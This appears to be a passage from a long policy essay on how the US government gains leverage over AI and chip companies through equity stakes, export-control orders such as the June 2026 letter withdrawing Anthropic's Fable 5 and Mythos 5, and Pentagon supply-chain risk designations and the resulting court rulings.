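The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also gave up terms in the original grants that let it reclaim money or share in unexpectedly high profits. However, it can buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent. This discourages Intel from selling its factories, because a sale would dilute the other shareholders.

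The government's stake in Intel is worth more than four times what it paid. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts the value at about $41 billion, after a recent fall from a peak of up to $61 billion. But Intel may not have agreed to the deal freely. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump announced it days after calling for the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign.

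Congress did not approve this or the administration's other stakes. Mint counts 43 such deals, worth about $30 billion, and cites analysts who say the legal authority for many of them is untested. It also quotes an expert who complains that the portfolio has many dealmakers but no chief investment officer. Nvidia could be next. Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in the company but was worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

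### A share of chip sales to China

The US government can also earn money from a company without owning any of it. It had a 15 per cent share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from certain chips sold to China, but earned little from Nvidia's H20 because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying it. For the more powerful H200, it asked for 25 per cent.

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so charging for an export licence is legally doubtful. The administration therefore used an import tariff for the H200. The chips travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, and the government collects the 25 per cent tariff when they enter the US.

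The income depends heavily on Beijing. If Chinese companies had received all the H200s they reportedly ordered, worth about $54 billion, the US government would have collected 25 per cent, or $13.5 billion. By August only about 20,000 chips were known to have arrived. At $27,000 each, the government's share would have been $135 million, or 1 per cent of the $13.5 billion.

A revenue share gives officials a financial reason to approve exports they might otherwise refuse on security grounds, although it gives the state no votes in the company.

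### OpenAI's 5 per cent and Sanders's 50 per cent

Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, reported in July that OpenAI was considering giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. He thinks this could improve the company's relations with the administration and prevent public hostility to the industry. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, describe a wider version of Sam Altman's idea, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each give 5 per cent to a public fund. They estimate that these stakes would total $800 billion. If the fund sold a tenth of its original shares each year and prices rose by 10 per cent a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade and then be empty. They would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's.

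Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly revenue from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robots. Each would have to give newly issued shares to a public fund until the fund held half of every class of shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to the fund, leaving its existing owners with half of the company.

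Seven commissioners would run the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by leaders in Congress, and at most four could be from one party. The commissioners would appoint as many directors as the fund's votes allowed, and those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare above profit without breaking their legal duties to the company.

The bill would also make companies separate their AI business from their other businesses within 90 days. Google would have to split off its AI laboratory, a far more drastic change than selling its Chrome browser, which a judge refused to require after a five-year case. The bill would bar any entity with another kind of business from holding an AI company. Read literally, this could force Amazon and Google to sell their stakes in Anthropic.

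Neither plan has become policy. After the July reports about OpenAI, Trump told TIME "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had reportedly held no such talks. Trump's advisers disagree about where the shares would go. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund.

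BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for Sanders's bill and gives its last action as referral to the Senate Finance Committee. It will lapse in early January unless the current Congress passes it. Sanders could introduce it again after the Democrats take control, but Trump could veto it.

### What the stakes would be worth at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's value at the $83 offer price at $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others can still claim. At $97 that becomes:

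$1.5 trillion × 97 ÷ 83 ≈ $1.75 trillion.

The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, so it is unlikely to pay a dividend soon. The table assumes an annual dividend of 1 per cent of the company's value. It also shows what the state would receive under the rule in Sanders's bill, which allows the fund to pay out 5 per cent of its value each year.

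| | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the stake | $87.5 billion | $875 billion |
| Yearly dividend, if the company paid 1 per cent | $0.9 billion | $8.75 billion |
| Yearly payout at 5 per cent of the stake's value | $4.4 billion | $44 billion |
| The same payout per American | about $13 | about $129 |
| General votes, if all the shares were Class A | 2.5 per cent | 25 per cent |
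| General votes with the same part of every class | 5 per cent | 50 per cent |

Voting power at Anthropic depends on share class. Half of the Class A shares carry only about 25 per cent of the general votes. The founders' single share carries a majority, although The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that they own only about 10 per cent of the company.

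Sanders's bill avoids this by taking half of every class, including the founders' share and the share with which the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The fund could then block any general proposal, and it could pass one with one other shareholder's support. The bill does not explain how to divide the votes of a class with only one share. If the fund and the trust each had half the votes, they would have to agree on those four directors.

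The payout is harder to achieve. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, promises every American more than $1,000 a year from all the companies together. The arithmetic is correct (5 per cent of $7 trillion, divided by 340 million people), but Anthropic's part, $44 billion, is nearly two-thirds of the company's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. The fund would probably have to sell shares to pay it. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding in the first year, its stake would fall from 50 to 47.5 per cent, and it could no longer block a proposal alone. For a company like Anthropic, the plan's promises of lasting control and large payments therefore conflict.

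### Would the government regulate its own company gently?

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that a government with shares is like a referee with a stake in the teams. If a safety order lowered Anthropic's value by 10 per cent, a government with 5 per cent of the company would lose $8.75 billion, and one with 50 per cent would lose $87.5 billion. The prospect of such losses could lead even honest officials to look for reasons against the order.

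The federal government already has an interest in company profits because it taxes them at 21 per cent, but the tax treats competitors alike. If customers moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, the Treasury would collect more tax from OpenAI, whereas a government that owned only Anthropic shares would lose part of its investment. Equal stakes in every large developer, which both Altman and Sanders propose, would remove the reason to favour one over another, but would still give officials a reason to protect them all from new competitors or from a rule that slowed the whole industry.

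China offers some evidence that state shareholdings are not the main cause of lenient treatment. Baidu had no state shareholder in Cheng and Lim's table, yet Wuhan let it run driverless taxis before national rules existed because the city wanted the investment and prestige. The CAC has little financial reason to be lenient with a company in which its fund owns 1 per cent. The danger of such a stake is that it gives the regulator a second way to control what the company publishes.

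Most of the American stakes are too new to show whether regulators have been lenient with the companies, but OpenAI could become a test. The FTC is investigating the company while the president considers buying into it. If the government took 5 per cent and the FTC then dropped the case without giving reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the case was weak or the stake had influenced the decision. Kalash warns that companies may offer small stakes as political insurance, since giving up 5 per cent could cost them less than strict regulation or a break-up.

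He proposes that governments hold non-voting shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price). This would stop officials from using shareholder votes to decide what a model may output. It would not make regulation stricter, because non-voting shares lose as much value as voting shares when a regulator acts.

Kalash would address that problem more directly by having an independent public fund hold the shares, so that no ministry that regulates or buys AI also owns part of an AI company. He would add a rule that state ownership brings no exemption from competition or liability law and no preference in government purchasing. The officials who decide on a safety order would then have no shares to protect, although they might still answer to a president who wants share prices to rise.

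Sanders's commission would have some independence from the president, who could remove its members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened such protections. The members would also have to publish their votes every quarter. The bill forbids the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, but Congress could still use other money for a rescue.

Even a well-protected fund would give voters a financial interest in AI companies. If every American received $1,000 a year from the fund, a rule that halved the companies' value would eventually cost a family of four $2,000 a year. Norway's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits this problem by owning at most 10 per cent of any listed company, according to TAG24. It also spreads its money across thousands of companies, so no single regulatory decision has much effect on what it can pay.

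## Ordering a model off the market: the US export-control letter of June 2026

In June 2026 a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took Anthropic's two newest models off the market. This was an act of direction, because Lutnick addressed a single company, cited a statute and threatened penalties. It is much less clear whether the statute gave him that power.

### From launch to recall

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was released to the public, and its safeguards blocked most work that could help someone attack computer systems. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive use. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release,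 according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the White House heard about it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives two accounts of what followed. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, says that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic says the weakness was narrow and exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

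Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats an official's claim that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. If so, officials made a request and turned it into an order when the company declined.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its main demand, that the company get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept their access, but the company couldn't check its users' nationality that evening, so it switched both models off for everyone.

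| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick imposes the licence requirement; Anthropic withdraws both models worldwide |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 18 June | Four members of the House, two from each party, send Lutnick 12 questions |
| 23 June | Legion, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
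| 26 June | Lutnick exempts a list of trusted partners for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The exemption of 26 June covered the organisations listed in an annex to Lutnick's second letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic still needed a licence to serve any other foreign person, so officials had the final say on its foreign customers. It is less certain that they had the same power in the case of GPT-5.6.

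According to Lutnick's third letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. The last promise is the broadest because it extends to future models, whereas the original order covered only two models.

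Anthropic gave a more specific list of its commitments: earlier access for officials to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant" amount of compute for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops more programming requests that are harmless. After the order ended, neither model needed a licence, but officials kept some of the influence it had given them. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on who else could have Mythos 5.

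### How the legal tool works

The June letter departed from the usual process for export controls. Normally, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, publishes a list of the goods, software and technology that need a licence, and exporters check whether their products are on it.

1. BIS can send one company an "is informed" letter, a private written notice that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The duty starts at once, with no public draft or comment period. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.
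2. The letter needs a ground in the regulations. Lutnick cited section 744.22(b), which BIS can use if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
3. Lutnick also cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
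4. To cover foreigners inside the United States, the letter relied on the idea of a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to India. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that the rule exempts permanent residents and people with certain protected status.
5. The company can apply for a licence, but under section 744.22 officials review applications with a presumption of denial. Anthropic therefore had more to gain from negotiating than from filling in the form.

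The first ground fits the order badly because it concerns the military intelligence services of a few countries, whereas Lutnick's requirement applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Japanese bank. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that foreign military intelligence might well want these models but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis.

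The second ground raises a procedural question. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), the four House members asked whether the department had skipped the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't need one. That may be enough for a letter under section 744.22, but it doesn't explain why the department could use the emerging-technology power without the steps the same act requires.

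### Is an answer from a model an export?

Even if the department could control Fable 5, it had to show that using the model amounts to exporting it. When a user in Toronto types a question, a server in the United States runs the model and sends back text, but not the weights.

Rozenshtein separates three things officials might be trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Answers might count if they contained information needed to build or use a controlled product, such as equipment for cyberattacks, but the great majority would not. The letter depended on treating access to the running model as the thing controlled, and that reading has the weakest support.

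BIS itself had taken the opposite view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of cloud software was not an export as long as the user received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026, the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power, but it is weaker evidence than the opinions because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that officials already claim.

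For foreigners inside the United States, the dispute is about what counts as a "release". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not a release. Someone who chats with Fable 5 does not see its weights or design.

The government would probably answer by pointing to distillation, in which a competitor sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, so that the new model picks up some of the original's abilities. On this view, anyone with access to a model can gradually acquire the technology behind it. Anthropic would find this awkward to deny, because it has often complained that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek distill its models.

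The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run but people can barely understand. Under the definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, giving a foreigner in the United States source code, "but not object code", is a deemed export. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, slowly and imperfectly. If sharing object code isn't a release despite that possibility, a chat shouldn't count as one just because distillation is possible.

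This is a good argument, though it has limits. The exception for object code applies only inside the United States, so it doesn't cover the user in Toronto. For that user, the department would have to show that a controlled item left the country, but only the model's answer did. A judge might also think distillation more practical than reverse engineering, given how often Anthropic has warned about it. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, and a limit on suspiciously heavy use would target it more precisely than a ban on every foreigner.

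The department could probably have defended a narrow order covering the model's weights, but its claim over ordinary use of the model looks weak. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the difficulty to export-control law, which governs the movement of things across borders, whereas Anthropic keeps the model in the United States and sells the use of it.

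### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, the company whose Canadian staff had lost access, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and Fable 5 was central to its programmers' work. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block in the meantime. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable's answers are informational materials, which a separate sanctions law protects from government controls.

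Anthropic did not join the suit. When reporters asked about it, the company said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

A customer has few ways to challenge such an order. People usually challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from that act. Legion therefore had to show that officials had exceeded their powers, which is harder than showing they had acted arbitrarily. In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, called an earlier version of this exemption unnecessary and recommended repealing it.

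No judge ruled on any of this. Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The department can still use the same reading of the law against another developer. Legion's founder, Arthur Rothrock, said he sued because of that possibility.

### Reactions abroad

Foreign governments lost access along with everyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, was evaluating the two models when Anthropic withdrew them. The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and lost it days after Anthropic offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The trusted partners of 26 June were all American.

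Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate and former interior minister, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the White House had just expressed the same fear about its own suppliers. On 5 June, a week before the administration had Anthropic cut off US allies, a presidential memorandum directed national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they relied on without the government's approval.

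In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disagrees with those who saw the order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. He thinks it may have answered a real security concern or been an overreaction, but was not a deliberate act against allies. American customers lost the models too, which supports his view of the motive. For a foreign ministry deciding which AI system to build on, though, the motive matters less than how quickly customers lost access.

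At the G7 summit in France that month, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the best models. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, thinks some countries may instead prefer weaker models that Washington can't withdraw, many of them Chinese. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, lists night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption among earlier products for which strict American controls encouraged foreign buyers to look elsewhere or develop their own. He adds that loose controls let technology reach hostile states, so he doesn't think there is a safe level between strict and loose.

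### Speed against reasons

If the Amazon researchers had found a route to large-scale attacks, every hour of public access would have helped attackers. A general rule takes months to write, while an "is informed" letter binds the company as soon as it arrives. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Officials also had a good reason to keep the technique secret, because others could have learned it if it were published.

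None of this required the government to hide what harm it feared, how serious that harm was or what Anthropic had to do to end the order. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. The emergency also explains withholding these details only for the first few days. By 15 June the two sides were meeting in Washington, and the government then had two more weeks to publish its reasons.

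The public evidence makes the order look disproportionate. Anthropic reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed both were extremely strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. All of this comes from the company or people on its side, but officials published nothing that outsiders could weigh against it. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

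By keeping its reasons private, the government also left room for worse explanations and, if those reasons were sound, damaged its own case. Froman mentions a rumour that officials were angry about a South Korean telecoms company's access to Mythos, and another that the order continued the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, encouraged the second rumour by publicly celebrating the controls.

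The order didn't match the danger very well either. An American criminal could have exploited the weakness as easily as a foreign one, but the letter left Americans free to use the model. It also shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers until the exception two weeks later, though some of them might have been needed for the repair. Officials probably targeted foreigners because export law was the power most readily available to them.

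### What a better order would contain

Officials may well use this power again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path in Executive Order 14409.

| | The June letter | A better order |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Legal provisions and a general risk, without the facts | A written finding on the harm, its severity and why milder steps would fail, with only the technique kept secret |
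| Scope | Both models and every foreign person | The dangerous ability or the suspect users; the whole model only if nothing narrower works |
| End date | "Until further notice" | A fixed date, after which officials need new evidence to continue |
| Appeal | No route quick enough to matter | A hearing within days before someone who did not issue the order |

The Atlantic Council article proposes that the government publish its criteria for restricting a model in advance and send each written finding to Congress within 48 hours. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess the model, and BIS could restrict it only based on that assessment. The article also warns that companies may stop sharing test results with the government if those results can be used to shut down their products, and suggests that the thresholds for review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer.

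A published standard would also make it harder to single out one company. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could describe the worrying abilities in a temporary category of its public control list, so that every developer would know which models were affected. If several models had the same ability, officials would then have to restrict all of them or explain why one was different.

The Atlantic Council article also proposes that emergency orders expire after 30 days. Lutnick's order lasted 18 days, so it would not have reached that limit, but the limit would still have changed the negotiations. A company that loses $20 million a day can lose at most $600 million under a 30-day order and $140 million under a seven-day one. An order that lasts "until further notice" doesn't limit the loss, so officials can demand more in return for lifting it, including promises about models that don't exist yet. An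 initial order of about a week, renewable on new evidence, would give the government time to deal with an emergency but much less time to bargain.

An appeal would have to move at the same pace. A judge could read the secret evidence in private and decide within days whether it supported the finding and whether a narrower order would be enough. Customers such as Legion should also be able to appeal, because a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next model may prefer not to.

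## Compelling or excluding a supplier under US defence law

Defence law lets the US government force a company to sell to it or exclude the company as a supplier. In February 2026, months before the export-control letter about Fable 5, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both at the same meeting. It then excluded Anthropic, and two federal courts have disagreed about whether the law allowed it to.

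### Priority orders and allocation

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that weapons makers could get what they needed ahead of civilian buyers. Some of its original powers have lapsed, including one to seize private property, but two strong ones remain.

- Priority orders. The president can require a company to accept an order that he considers necessary for national defence, and to fill it before other orders. Each such order carries a rating. DX orders, which need the defence secretary's approval, come before DO orders, and DO orders come before everything unrated.
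- Allocation. The president can direct who gets materials, services and facilities. Before he controls the general civilian market for a material, he has to find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in another way.

Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 servers and has promised 950 of them to ordinary customers. If the Pentagon places a DO order for 200, the company has to take 150 away from those customers. If a DX order for 900 then arrives, only 100 servers are left for the DO order and none for anyone else.

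The act protects the company if customers who lost their servers sue for damages. Wilfully refusing a priority order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a company of Anthropic's size, though the prison term might deter its executives. A priority order is a clear case of direction, since the company keeps its property and gets paid but cannot refuse the order.

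The act also has less coercive provisions, including loans and other incentives to increase production, and voluntary agreements with industry, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that President Trump used the provision on voluntary agreements in June 2026 to deal with munitions shortages during the war with Iran.

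Presidents have applied the act to ventilators, baby formula and fire hoses. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence and turned the act into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. The fire hose example supports his point, but in these cases the government mostly asked companies for more of an ordinary product, and sooner, which is much less than the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic.

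### The 2023 order on AI reporting

The act also lets the president demand information from industry. In 2011 President Obama used this power to make telecoms companies disclose the foreign-made equipment in their networks.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI companies. Any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

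The order did not require anyone to get permission, so officials gained information but no say over releases. Critics doubted that a law about defence production could authorise regular reporting requirements for commercial software. No court settled the question, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its detailed rules. He did not change the act, so a later president could make the same demand.

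### Could the act change a model or its terms?

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thinks that what the Act allows depends on what officials demand, and that its ambiguities could help either side. Officials might want the same model without the contractual limits on its use, or they might want Anthropic to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain tasks. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

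The first demand doesn't change the product, so the government could say it is only ordering something Anthropic already makes. Anthropic could answer that the terms are part of what it sells, and that Claude without them is a different product. Commerce Department regulations help Anthropic because they normally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. But the regulations also let the department direct the supplier to accept such an order.

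Retraining looks much more like making a new product. The government has a textual argument, because the act defines services to include the development of critical technology. But a court might apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before officials claim a power of great economic or political importance. The ventilator orders are a weak precedent. In March 2020 Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators, which it did not normally sell, but the company had already agreed to build them with a specialist manufacturer. An unwilling laboratory would be a harder case, and the Pentagon might not want to rely on a model that its makers had retrained under protest.

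The Pentagon never carried out this threat against Anthropic, so no court has ruled on either demand.

### Two laws for shutting a supplier out

The government, like any buyer, can stop buying from a supplier, but a supply-chain risk designation also keeps the supplier's products out of what other contractors deliver. Two statutes allow this designation. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code dates from 2011, when Congress was worried about hidden flaws in equipment from a global industry. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

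| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any federal agency, for that agency's purchases |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more broadly |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add a malicious function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add a malicious function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
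| Warning to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, which officials can postpone if security is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | The federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Under both statutes, officials must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. They must also inform Congress. For section 3252, Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment by the department's under secretary for intelligence.

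### Two limits and one demand

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and relations were good for a long time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

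In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked for a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made that clause the standard for the department's AI contracts on 9 January 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The first reason is a warning any manufacturer might give, and better models could make it obsolete. The second is a judgement that the law is inadequate, which an elected government could more easily resent.

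Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

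That last sentence was the most dangerous for Anthropic. Losing the $200 million agreement would have done little harm, since it was worth about two days of the company's sales in the first half of 2026. But read literally, the sentence would have forced companies such as Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon and hosts Anthropic's models, to choose between the two. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year.

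The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed designations under both statutes the next day. On 4 March, the day the notice reached Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), the company did not receive the determination at issue in the appeals case until 19 March.

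### The California rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company objecting to an exclusion under the 2018 act petitions the appeals court in Washington directly. The challenges to the section 3252 designation and the two social media announcements went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

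Lin suspended all three on 26 March. The government had already begun to back away from Hegseth's wording. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told her that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, and that under that designation they could even use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system. The department later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

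On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her main finding was that the government had punished the company for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment. Much of her evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that Anthropic's refusal to sign would have led it to act the same way even if the company had stayed silent. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

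She also found that the designation did not fit section 3252. The statute is about covert acts by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over the terms of a contract. Michael had first warned that the company might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. The government's lawyers then argued instead that a future version might contain something harmful, which is possible with any AI supplier. They said Anthropic differed from other suppliers because the Pentagon could no longer trust it.

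The department's procedure was also poor. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. The department had not explained to Congress which milder measures it had considered. Lin held that Anthropic was denied due process because it had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. The company lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

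### The appeals ruling of 25 September

In the Washington case, three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation, so the exclusion under section 4713 stayed in force throughout. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with a court managing military purchases during a war.

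On 25 September the same judges upheld the Anthropic ban two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, he reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, that this affects how the product works, and that the statute concerns what a supplier does to the product, regardless of motive.

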